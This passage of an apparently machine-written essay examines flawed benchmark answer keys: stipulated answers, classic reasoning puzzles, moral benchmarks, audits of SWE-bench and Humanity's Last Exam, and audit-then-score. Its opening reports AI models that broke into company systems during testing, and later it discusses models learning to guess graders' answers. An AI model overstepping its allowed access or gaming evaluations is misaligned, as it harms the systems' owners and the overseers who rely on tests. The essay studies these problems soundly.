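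The internal model's decision to stop shows that a model could act on contrary evidence during such an exercise, although this one had already broken into a system by then. Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, and is rightly cautious about calling this a trend. There were only three incidents, and the models faced different exercises with different clues. Perhaps Opus 4.7 would have stopped if it had seen what the internal model saw.

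The experimenters should still have checked that the declaration was true. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SC Media that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control" (*Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, 2026). Experimenters who log in with the agent's own account and tools, as described earlier, would also see whether the agent can reach anything that the prompt says is absent.

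To score conduct in such a test, an experimenter has to record when the system first saw evidence against the declaration. It is reasonable for the system to act on the declaration until then, but once it has seen the evidence, it is expected to stop and report the conflict. If the experimenter scores only the final outcome, a system that never saw a warning sign gets the same mark as one that saw it and carried on.

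## When an answer is correct only because the benchmark says so

An answer key that lists 45 units for a shelf that holds 40 is a simple case of benchmark fiat. A fiat is an order that takes effect because someone with authority gives it. The phrase "benchmark fiat" has no settled technical definition, and it covers three faults, each with its own remedy.

| Fault | Example from the warehouse | Remedy |
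|---|---|---|
| A factual answer without adequate support | The key lists 45, and nobody has counted | Count the shelf |
| A true answer the system had no evidence for | The key lists 40, and the agent sees only a database that shows 38 | Open the count log to the agent, or change the question |
| A disputed norm presented as a fact | The key lists 38 units "available to sell", because the experimenter leaves out returned goods that nobody has inspected | State the rule in the question |

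Whether returned goods are available to sell has no single correct answer until someone chooses a rule. Everyone may agree that 40 units are on the shelf and that customers returned two of them, but still disagree about whether those two are available, and neither counting nor better access would settle the disagreement.

### Stipulations that need no evidence

Some answers are correct because someone decided what they would be. A bishop moves diagonally under the rules of chess, and a fictional detective has a brother because the novelist wrote one. A programmer who generates a simulated warehouse with 45 units knows the stock because she set it.

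To test whether an answer is correct only because the benchmark says so, an experimenter can write the stipulation into the question, then check whether the answer now follows from what the system can see and whether the question is still the one the reported score is about. "Under the rules of chess, may a bishop move sideways?" passes both checks. "Suppose the warehouse has 45 units. How many does it have?" passes only the first, because the question is no longer about the real stock. An answer key of 45 for the real stock was therefore correct only because the benchmark said so. "Leaving out returned goods that nobody has inspected, how many units are available to sell?" passes both if the agent can see which goods are waiting for inspection.

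Stipulating the rules of a game or the text of a novel doesn't settle every question about it. The rules of chess define which moves are legal, but the best move in a position follows from those rules without anyone choosing it, so an answer key can list the wrong one. Similarly, a novel may leave open whether a character lied, and an answer key that says she did needs support from the text.

Generated data raises a similar problem. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a paper on how researchers construct ground truths, mentions a study that inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to test how well people and models detect them. The experimenters know where they put the nodules, so that part of the answer key is certain. But a scan could also contain a real nodule that everyone missed, and if a model found it, the test would count it as a false alarm. How well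 the score predicts the detection of real cancer also depends on how closely the artificial nodules resemble real ones, which the experimenters can't settle by definition.

### The Monty Hall problem

Psychologists who test human reasoning have argued for decades about whether their own answer keys are right. The Monty Hall problem shows how easily an answer key can include an unnoticed assumption. A game show contestant chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered that switching wins two times in three. About 10,000 readers wrote to her magazine, most of them to say that she was wrong.

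Suppose the contestant chose door 1 and the host opened door 3. If the car is behind door 2, which has a probability of 1/3, the host had no choice. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others. Call the chance that he opens door 3 in that case *q*. The probability that the car is behind door 1 and he opens door 3 is then *q*/3, so:

P(switching wins) = (1/3) / (1/3 + *q*/3) = 1 / (1 + *q*)

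The familiar answer of 2/3 is correct only if *q* is 1/2, meaning that the host picks at random when he has a choice.

| How the host behaves | Chance that switching wins after he opens door 3 |
|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat, and picks at random when he has a choice | 2/3 |
| Always reveals a goat, and opens door 3 whenever he can | 1/2 |
| Always reveals a goat, and opens door 3 only when he must | 1 |
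| Doesn't know where the car is, and happens to reveal a goat | 1/2 |
| Offers a switch only when the first choice was right | 0 |

Morgan and colleagues made the point about *q* in *The American Statistician* in 1991, and argued that vos Savant had given the right advice for the wrong reason. As long as the host always reveals a goat and always offers a switch, the chance of winning by switching, 1/(1 + *q*), can't fall below 1/2, so switching is never worse than staying. An answer key with "switch" as the correct answer therefore needs fewer assumptions than one with "2/3".

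There is also a good argument for 2/3. A contestant who knows nothing about the host's habits has no reason to think he prefers door 3 to door 2, so on average she should expect *q* to be 1/2. Her evidence then supports 2/3, even if this particular host always opens door 3 when he can and the true frequency is 1/2. It is also the right answer to the slightly different question of how often a contestant who always switches will win. She loses only when her first choice was right, which happens one time in three whatever *q* is.

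More importantly, the magazine printed the question without the rule that the host must always reveal a goat and offer a switch. If he makes the offer only to contestants who have already picked the car, switching always loses. Vos Savant stated the intended rules in a later column.

Even so, by her account, nearly all the letters she read accepted the intended rules and argued that the chances must be even because two doors remained, which doesn't follow. People can get a question wrong even when it is incomplete and its answer key is open to dispute. An experimenter who gave this puzzle to an AI system would need to see the assumptions behind the answer. An answer of 1/2 is correctly reasoned if the system assumed the host opens doors without knowing where the prize is, but not if it relied only on there being two doors left.

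### The taxicab problem

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised another well-known test of judgement in the early 1970s. In one version, 85% of the cabs in a city are blue and 15% are green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says that it was green. A court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants must give the probability that the cab was green.

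Of every 100 cabs, 15 are green, and the witness would call 12 of those green. The other 85 are blue, and he would call 17 of those green. So when he says "green", he is right in 12 cases out of 29, or 41%. A typical participant answers 80%, the accuracy of the witness. Psychologists took this as evidence that people neglect *base rates*, meaning how common something is before any specific evidence comes in.

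The 41% requires that the witness made errors at the same rates on the night as he did in court. Michael Birnbaum disputed this in 1983. Research on perception suggests that a witness's error rates depend partly on how clear a look he requires before he will say "green", and a witness who knows that green cabs are rare may require a clearer one. Suppose that on the street he calls only 43% of green cabs green, but also only 3% of blue ones. The probability that the cab was green becomes:

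(0.15 × 0.43) / (0.15 × 0.43 + 0.85 × 0.03) = 72%

These two rates are illustrative, but a standard model of perception predicts roughly the same rates for a witness with the same eyesight who tries to make as few mistakes as possible. The court can't tell from its results whether he behaves this way unless it tested him with the mix of colours he would see on the street.

The 41% answer also depends on the assumption that a cab in a hit-and-run accident is as likely to be green as any other cab in the city. If green cabs were involved in half of such accidents, the starting probability would be 50% and the correct answer would be 80%, the answer participants gave. Tversky and Kahneman found that people did use the base rate when it had an obvious causal link to the accident, as when the problem gave each company's share of accidents instead of its share of cabs. They saw this as a bias,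 because the two figures were meant to be equally informative. A critic can reply that a company's share of accidents is better evidence about who caused one.

Still, probably few participants reached 80% by reasoning about accident rates. Others may have given the same answer because they believed the city's mix of cabs was irrelevant, forgot about it, or never understood how to use it.

### Whether the participants or the experimenters erred

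*Reason and Rationality*, a review of this dispute, uses "Standard Picture" to mean the view that the norms of good reasoning come from logic, probability theory and decision theory. What it calls the pessimistic interpretation is that people break these norms so often because they lack the underlying competence and rely on rough shortcuts. The alternative is that they know the right principles but sometimes slip in applying them, as a fluent speaker may garble a sentence when tired.

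The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), argued that no experiment could support the pessimistic interpretation that people are irrational. He thought norms of reasoning get their authority from ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are acceptable, so a theory that condemned those intuitions wholesale would undermine its own norms. Experiments could show that people had made slips or lacked education, or that the experimenter had applied the wrong norm, as Cohen thought had happened with the taxicab problem.

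Some bad inferences are popular, which is a problem for this argument. Many people feel that tails is "due" after a run of heads, and some still feel it after thinking it over. If their considered intuitions set the standard, the inference is correct for them, even though they will lose money on average if they bet at the odds it implies. Cohen was right that the experimenters' authority did not make 41% correct, but the participants' agreement can't make an answer correct either.

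The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed the answer keys on other grounds. He argued that statisticians disagree about what probability means. On a strict frequency view, it applies to long runs of events and not to a single cab, so an answer about that cab can't violate the laws of probability. He also argued that shortcuts that look irrational in a laboratory may work well in the environments where people use them. Many more people find the expected answer when they see counts, such as 12 out of 29, instead of percentages, which suggests that the format caused some of the failures.

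Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had never claimed people were generally irrational, and that the errors shrank but did not vanish when problems used counts. They also pointed to norms that are much harder to dispute. In one experiment, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Most rated it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right on any interpretation of probability that assigns the statements a number, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer answered that "probable" can also mean "plausible" in everyday speech, and that participants may have been judging plausibility.

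Neither side is right about every item. The answer key for the Linda problem depends on one word, which an experimenter can replace. The key for the taxicab problem depends on assumptions about the witness's behavior and who causes accidents, which the problem leaves out. The fairest test is to add the missing assumptions and ask again. If participants learn that both companies' cabs have the same accident rate and that the witness's error rates were the same that night as in court, those who still answer 80% have made a mistake. The same procedure works for AI systems and is easier to run, because an experimenter can give a system both versions without the first answer affecting the second.

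### Moral benchmarks

Adding assumptions is harder when the question is what someone ought to do. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. A benchmark needs a ground truth, so a moral benchmark needs moral facts that its makers can know. Moral realists believe that such facts exist. Error theorists think all moral claims are false, and non-cognitivists think moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. A researcher who reports that one model is more ethical than another takes a side in this dispute, usually without noticing.

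LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people around the world how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable accident. Players chose, for instance, whether the car should spare its passengers or the pedestrians, and the young or the old. A developer could score a model by how often it agrees with the average player. But LaCroix and Luccioni point out that the data describe what people say they want a car to do, and it doesn't follow that the car ought to do it. In the published version of their paper, they acknowledge that the experiment's creators were careful to present it as descriptive. Several of the creators nevertheless later used the data in a proposal for automated ethical decisions.

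They have another objection to using dilemmas as test items. Philosophers invented cases such as the runaway trolley, which will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, to bring out conflicts between moral theories. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, would divert the trolley and would also push a man off a bridge to stop it. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push him, because that would use him merely as a means. "Moral dilemmas have no right answer, by design," they write, so an answer key that lists one defeats their purpose.

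This is a strong argument against dilemma benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that every moral benchmark is impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that there is no moral ground truth if moral realism is false, but they don't claim to know whether it is false. To cover the case where it is true, they argue that a system in the real world will meet rare situations that no test contains. That is a good reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee of good behaviour, but it applies equally to tests of driving or medical diagnosis, which can still have correct answers.

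Most moral questions are not dilemmas. LaCroix and Luccioni note that rival theories often recommend the same action, and a test could include only those cases. An error theorist would still deny that the answer key records moral facts. But a developer who learns that a model approves of robbing patients for fun has learned something important, whichever account of moral language is correct.

A more direct reply is to measure something that does have a true value. An experimenter can ask how often a model's choices match those of a named population in a named survey, or whether its actions comply with a particular hospital's code of conduct. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that there may be facts about social conventions, but they object that people who claim to benchmark ethics seem to mean something else. They suggest researchers report results in the form "Model M aligns with the set of values,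 V, in context, C". A result in this form passes the earlier check on stipulations, provided nobody later shortens it to "Model M is ethical".

An answer key based on a population's majority view hides how divided the respondents were. If 55% choose one action and 45% the other, the key awards 1 for the first and 0 for the second, just as it would if the split were 99 to 1. Scoring each answer by the share of respondents who chose it would give 0.55 and 0.45, which reflects the close split. The items also need enough detail for the question to have an answer. Some ethics tests leave out context that the judgement depends on, and others include items that a model can answer without ethical reasoning because one option is physically impossible.

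### How fiat does harm

The most obvious harm is to systems that answer well, which lose points when the evidence supports a different answer from the key and the scoring rule accepts only the key. This can change the ranking, because systems differ in how often they share the benchmark makers' assumptions. Suppose 90 of 100 items have sound keys and the other 10 have keys that the evidence contradicts. One system answers 90% of the sound items correctly and follows the evidence on the other 10, so it scores 81. Another answers only 80% of the sound items correctly but gives the makers' answer on all of the other 10, so it scores 82 and ranks above the better reasoner.

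Scoring answers by fiat may also teach systems to guess what the benchmark's makers want. This depends on three conditions. The first is that developers train or select systems by their scores, which they commonly do. The second is that systems can predict the makers' answers from something other than the evidence. This is easy for a famous puzzle, since a model trained on many accounts of the Monty Hall problem can reply "2/3" without checking how the host behaves in the version it was given. The third is that the habit carries over to other tasks, which is the least certain because a system might learn to guess only on questions that look like tests. Even then, its scores would be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary questions.

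When the answer key contains a disputed norm, it also misleads the people who rely on the score. LaCroix and Luccioni imagine a company that trains a self-driving car on the Moral Machine data, scores highly on the same data, and advertises the car as more ethical than its competitor's. The score buyers see measures agreement with the players of an online game. Most buyers would have no reason to check this, so those who disagree with the norm would not know to object.

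A norm can be just as hard to notice in a benchmark that looks purely factual. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, based on a field guide. The guide listed some mushrooms as of unknown edibility, and the makers of the dataset labelled these poisonous. That label is sensible as a precaution but unsupported as a statement of fact. Because the dataset did not keep the third category, later users can't tell which of the mushrooms labelled poisonous are known to be so. Högberg and colleagues say nobody knows how many published conclusions would have been different if the dataset had kept it.

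### Constructed does not imply arbitrary

Högberg and colleagues use the mushrooms to argue, much more broadly, that every ground truth is a human construction and not an objective truth. Somebody always decides which sources to trust, which instruments to use, which categories to allow and who assigns the labels, and different decisions would have produced a different key. If this made every key equally good, there would be no point in objecting to answers set by fiat, because all answers would be set that way.

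Their examples don't support that conclusion. In one, researchers catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars and counted a crater as fresh only if they had images of the site from before and after the impact. Some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because nobody had photographed the site in time. That criticism is sensible, but it assumes that there is a fact about when the crater formed and that the label is wrong about it.

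In another example, a model sorted the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. The researchers then grouped the same pixels into five broader types, and a newly trained model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody can call either set of labels the right one without knowing its purpose, such as choosing a landing site for a rover. The two scores should also be compared with caution. Merging categories keeps every correct answer correct and stops some mistakes from counting, so part of the improvement probably came from the easier task.

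Choosing whether to sort terrain into 14 types or five means choosing what question to ask, and people with different purposes can reasonably choose differently. But once the question is fixed, nobody can choose the answer, and a key that labelled sand as bedrock would be wrong under either scheme. Similarly, an experimenter in the warehouse can decide whether "stock" includes uninspected returns, but if she decides that it does, she can't also decide that the shelf holds 45.

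The best evidence that answer keys are not arbitrary is that observations outside the benchmark can show that a key is badly constructed. Högberg and colleagues cite a study of publicly available medical scans that the makers of the datasets had processed without documenting it. The processing made the test artificially easy, and performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans. If the key had been no better or worse than any other, the new scans could not have shown that anything was wrong with it.

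The claim by Högberg and colleagues is most convincing when people disagree without anyone having made a mistake, such as when readers differ over whether a sentence sounds positive or negative. A majority vote then creates a single answer where there wasn't one, and the spread of opinions may be the better reference value. But Högberg and colleagues call ground truths arbitrary only "to some degree", and they want researchers to build better ones, which would make no sense if all were equally good.

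Their most useful proposal is to build several answer keys for the same problem and score the systems against each. In the warehouse, one key would count uninspected returns as available to sell and another would not. If the same agent wins under both, the disputed rule did not affect the ranking. If the winner changes, then before recommending either agent, the experimenter has to say which rule the manager uses.

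## Wrong answer keys and how they are corrected

One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the quantities nor their ratio can be negative, but the answer key gave −√2. A physicist who reviewed the item for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that its writer had the right algebra but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong for giving the correct answer, 2 − √2.

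An arithmetic error in an answer key is a plain mistake, unlike a disputed norm, and anyone can fix it by redoing the sum. Auditors seldom check every item, so it is harder to establish how common such errors are.

### How often keys fail on inspection

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. A system receives the code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. These tests are the answer key, and the system succeeds if the repaired code passes all of them. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, after three engineers had independently reviewed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described another check, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they still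 found many tests that reject correct fixes.

OpenAI advised researchers to switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise*, after auditing that set too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the flaws to the tasks being drawn from real software projects, which left many tasks too strict, too vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found that some tests accepted only the exact class names used by the project's maintainers. A system can only guess those names unless it has memorised the project's code.

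The research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath mathematics problems in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used outside experts, AI models and in-house reviewers to check all of HLE. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used statistics to pick out suspicious items in nine benchmarks. Specialists then reviewed those items, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker.

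| Benchmark and auditor | Items checked | What counted as an error | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | Tests that reject correct fixes | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI | 731 public tasks | Broken tests or descriptions | About 30% |
| SWE-bench Pro, LessWrong post | Whole set | Tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests | 15–24% |
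| FrontierMath, Epoch AI | Whole set | Errors that the update addressed | 42% |
| HLE, Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | Fault in the question, answer or worked solution | 46% repaired, 28% left uncertain |
| HLE physics questions, Ansari and colleagues | 98 of 202, all failed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Faulty question or reference value | 88% |
| CMT-Benchmark (physics of materials), Ansari and colleagues | All 50 questions | Faulty question or reference value | 60% |
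| Nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues | The 50 most suspicious items in each | Ambiguous question, wrong key or faulty grading | Up to 84% |

The percentages are not comparable with one another because the auditors chose items in different ways and counted different faults. The 46% for HLE, for example, is not a rate of wrong answers, because ten of the 19 defect types on Zhai and colleagues' list concern only the worked solution. A repaired question may therefore have had the right answer before the repair.

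### Audits of failed items

The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is the share of bad tasks among the 138 audited. Those 82 bad tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Tests that reject correct fixes are probably much rarer among those 362, because such tests make systems fail and o3 solved these tasks more reliably. But a test that is too lax accepts wrong fixes, so its task can end up among the successes, which weren't audited. Likewise, the 88% for the HLE physics questions is 86 out of 98, but those 86 make up 43% of the full 202.

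Auditing only failures also affects the corrected scores. Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty physics questions and tested GPT-5.6 Sol again on the other 116. Its average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but its number of correct answers fell from about 96 out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so the entire rise came from the smaller number of questions. A high score was also very likely because the model had given accepted answers to 104 of those 116 questions in the run used to select questions for the audit.

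It is still right to remove bad questions and not count them against the model. But no one reviewed the 104 accepted answers, some of which may have matched a wrong key, or the questions that only other models failed. The result for CMT-Benchmark is more convincing because specialists reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's average there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, or from about 31 correct answers to about 43.

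### Separating the model's errors from the grader's and the benchmark's

Ansari and colleagues sort each rejected answer into one of three categories. A *model error* is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference value. A *grader error* is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong. A *benchmark error* is a fault in the question or the reference value. This category takes precedence over the other two.

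In one grader error, the key gave the tension in a rope tied around three balls as √6*P*/18, and the model answered *P*/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but a program that compared them symbol by symbol gave no credit. In a typical benchmark error, a question about how long an electron takes to reach a detector gives neither a distance nor a speed, but the key lists 33 nanoseconds. The model correctly answered that the information was insufficient.

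The table covers the four benchmarks in which the reviewers looked only at answers the original grader had rejected.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics questions | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections, about 5%, were the model's fault, but that number is uncertain. Two reviewers examined 196 of the cases and chose the same category for 71% of them, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Most of the disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, but in 22 cases one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, it would account for at most 34 of the 250 rejections, so most would still not be its fault. A larger worry is that the reviewers also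 saw a preliminary review written by an AI system. People tend to adopt suggested labels, so it may have led both reviewers to the same mistake.

Wrong keys and grading faults need different remedies, because correcting the key doesn't fix a grader that fails to recognise correct answers. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Truong and colleagues found faults in about 30 of the first 100 questions. Roughly 28 were grading faults, such as accepting "$7" but not "$7.00". One question was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. Checking only the questions and keys would have given a fault rate of 2%.

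Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a wrong answer key caused a low score. The answers to CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, are secret, so Ansari and colleagues had specialists solve 56 of the problems from scratch. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against the specialists' answers, before anyone repaired a question. The company Artificial Analysis, which can submit answers for official grading, had reported 32.3% on all 70. The 14 missing problems can't explain the gap, since the model would still have scored 66% overall if it had failed every one. The official key or grader may be at fault. The model may also have benefited from the tools it had in this run, or the new key may contain errors in the model's favor, since a single specialist established each answer and was free to use AI tools. Without the official answers, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

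### How wrong keys change a ranking

The earlier example in which the better reasoner ranked lower is one case of a general formula. Suppose a share *r* of the reference values is wrong. A system answers a share *a* of the sound items correctly, and on the others it matches the wrong key with probability *m*. Then:

score = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rm*

With *r* = 0.10, a strong system with *a* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.05 scores 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%. A weaker one with *a* = 0.90 and *m* = 0.60 scores 0.81 + 0.06 = 87%, so it ranks higher.

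The weaker system scores higher if its advantage in *m* is more than (1 − *r*)/*r* times its deficit in *a*. At *r* = 0.10 that factor is 9, so overturning a 5-point lead takes a 45-point advantage in matching wrong keys. At *r* = 0.30, OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro, 12 points are enough. Since *m* can't differ by more than 100 points, a lead of *d* can't be overturned if *r* is below *d*/(1 + *d*). That threshold is about 4.8% wrong keys for a 5-point lead and about 1% for a one-point lead.

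Small error rates in an answer key matter most on benchmarks where the leading systems score almost the same. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K that moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

A system can get a high *m* by making the same mistakes as the people or models that wrote the key, or by having seen the answers. OpenAI cited such exposure, called contamination, as another reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. A model that remembers a project's code can produce the exact class name that an unfair test requires.

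The formula also gives a ceiling of 1 − *r* for the score of a perfect system that never matches a wrong key. If the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified rejected every fix written without knowledge of the tests, that ceiling would be 83.6%. OpenAI noted that the best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures reflected the models or the dataset. The ceiling is rough because a flawed test may accept some correct fixes and reject others, but a slowdown just below it is weak evidence about the models.

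### Finding suspicious items

Checking every item is expensive. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Truong and colleagues therefore look for odd patterns in the response matrix of systems and items. They begin with the assumption behind any average score, that one number can summarise a system's ability. They show that the probability of a correct answer must then follow the *Rasch model*:

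P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *z*))

Here θ is the system's ability and *z* is the item's difficulty. Under this model a better system has a better chance of getting every item right, so the results on any two items should never be negatively correlated across systems. If strong systems tend to fail an item that weak ones get right, the item may be flawed. The method computes each item's average correlation with all the others and sends the 50 items with the lowest averages to an expert.

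In AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, one prompt used heavy slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, to test whether models would produce a harmful stereotype. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and scored higher than models that understood the request. The method also led reviewers to copying errors. In a Thai exam, image-to-text software had apparently misread the numeral seven as three, which removed the correct option.

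The approach depends on the systems making different mistakes. A wrong key can't be detected from the response matrix if every system matches it or every system misses it. A sound item can also look suspicious if it tests an unusual skill. Truong and colleagues found that their method improved with more models from more developers, and recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The systems' answers determine which items an expert reviews, but the expert decides whether those items are flawed.

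### Repairing a question

An auditor who finds a bad item can remove it or fix it. Removing it is quicker but can change what the benchmark measures, for instance if the ambiguous questions were also the hardest. Fixing it risks making the question easier. One CritPt problem about the energy of a quantum system didn't specify which of two common conventions it used, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer wrote out the intended formula and changed nothing else, so the calculation was as hard as before.

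Zhai and colleagues used a longer procedure for HLE. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models then attempted the question repeatedly, and in-house reviewers considered the experts' notes and any sharp disagreement between the models' answers and the key. This left 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently revised the questions that looked repairable, each fixing the question first, then the solution, then the answer. An in-house reviewer chose one version or combined the two, changing as little as possible and keeping what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 repaired questions.

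The other 689 went into a separate set, each with a note on why it was uncertain and what kind of expert might resolve it. This was better than forcing a verdict, which would have replaced one unsupported claim with another. The eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average from the revision, and 30 to 40 on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong.

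### Audit-then-score

Some answers are so laborious to check that even well-qualified people often get them wrong. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied *deep research reports*, long documents that AI agents write after searching the web. Testing a system that checks these reports requires knowing which sentences the scientific literature supports, and checking one sentence can take hours. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students, had them pose questions in areas where they had published, and let them pick the reports they felt most confident judging.

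The researchers hid 143 sentences whose correct labels they already knew among the others. They had falsified 120 of these, for example by swapping the findings of two cited papers or by changing one gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. Working alone, the experts labelled only 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Rejecting every sentence would have scored 84%, so the 60.8% mainly reflects how often the experts missed a planted error. Their accuracy on ordinary sentences could be higher or lower.

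The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, called *audit-then-score*, treats the answer key as open to challenge:

1. Experts label every sentence. Their labels become the first version of the key.
2. A system, the *challenger*, judges the same sentences without seeing the key, and gives its evidence for each verdict.
3. Whenever its verdict differs from the key, that evidence goes to an auditor, together with any reasons already on file for the current label.
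4. The auditor accepts the challenge only if the new evidence is stronger.
5. The maintainers enter the accepted changes in a new, numbered version of the key.
6. They score the challenger against that new version.

The same experts acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each time. DeepFact-Eval is Huang and colleagues' own checking agent.

| Round | Challenger | Experts' accuracy on the 143 hidden sentences |
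|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The percentages reported for the first audit, converted into counts, show where the improvement came from. The expert was wrong and the challenger right on 40 sentences, and the expert accepted the correction on 32 of them. The expert was right and the challenger wrong on another 23, and the expert wrongly accepted the challenger's answer on four. Both were wrong on another 16, and all 16 labels stayed wrong. After the audit the experts were more accurate than the challenger, which was right on about 73% of the sentences, so they weren't simply copying it.

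Some of the gain may come from the extra time, since no comparison group re-examined the sentences without a challenger. The three audits together took only about a third of the experts' total hours, because the number of sentences that needed work fell from 621 to 182. Auditing a random three-quarters of the disputes would have produced 89.5% accuracy by the last round, almost as good as auditing them all.

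### When a system can contest its own key

Letting a system challenge the answer key can compromise the key's independence, depending on how the challenge is settled. If the warehouse key gives 41 and the agent objects that the count log shows 40, someone can recount the shelf, and the agent has only suggested where to look. An auditor who instead compares two written arguments is more open to the system's influence, since the system's argument may be more convincing only because it is better written.

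Even a perfect auditor would leave some wrong keys in place, because a system only contests keys it disagrees with, so wrong keys that match its answers survive. Take the two systems from the ranking example and 1,000 items, 100 of which have wrong keys. The strong system matches 5 of the wrong keys, and the weak one matches those 5 and 55 more. Suppose that each system answers every other item correctly and that the auditor never makes a mistake.

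| Who may contest the key | Wrong keys left | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| Only the weak system | 60 | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Both systems | 5 | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| Both, and the auditor also checks every undisputed item | 0 | 95.0% | 85.0% |

When only the weak system may object to answer keys, the auditor correctly changes 40 of them, and the weak system still ranks first. Letting both systems object reverses the ranking but leaves five wrong keys that neither has reason to question.

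Huang and colleagues' own results are open to this objection. DeepFact-Eval challenged the key in two rounds and then scored 83.4% on it, compared with 69.1% for the best rival using the same underlying model. Five of the rival systems had no chance to challenge the key. Huang and colleagues report that none of them did better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden sentences, where challenges could not change the answers. DeepFact-Eval is therefore probably the best of the group, but the 14-point margin may overstate its lead.

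One safeguard against this danger is to hide from the auditor which side each argument came from. In the main study, the experts knew which verdicts were the agent's, though not how good the agent was. Huang and colleagues used stricter blinding when they compared DeepFact-Eval with an older benchmark, SciFact. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 SciFact labels. In 12 of these cases, SciFact's own evidence did not support its label. For the other 17, experts read both explanations without knowing their source. They preferred SciFact's in six cases and the system's in four, and couldn't decide in seven, so they evidently didn't just side with the newer system.

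The auditor should also be able to open and check the evidence, such as a passage in a named paper. A fluent explanation without a source is closer to the unexplained "45" in a prompt. Requiring a second AI system to agree to each change seems to add little. When Huang and colleagues tried this, accuracy in the last round was 90.2%, compared with 90.9% without it.

The most important step is to check some items that nobody disputes. In the example where only the weak system may object, it agrees with the key on 870 items, and the key is wrong on 60 of them. A random sample of 100 would turn up about seven errors, enough to show that the key needs a wider audit. If the sample turned up none, the experimenter could be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of the undisputed keys were wrong. Huang and colleagues plan a similar check, in which experts re-examine the key once accumulated changes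 exceed 5% of its labels. This check matters more because they intend to have AI agents do most of the routine auditing, and those agents may share the challengers' mistakes.

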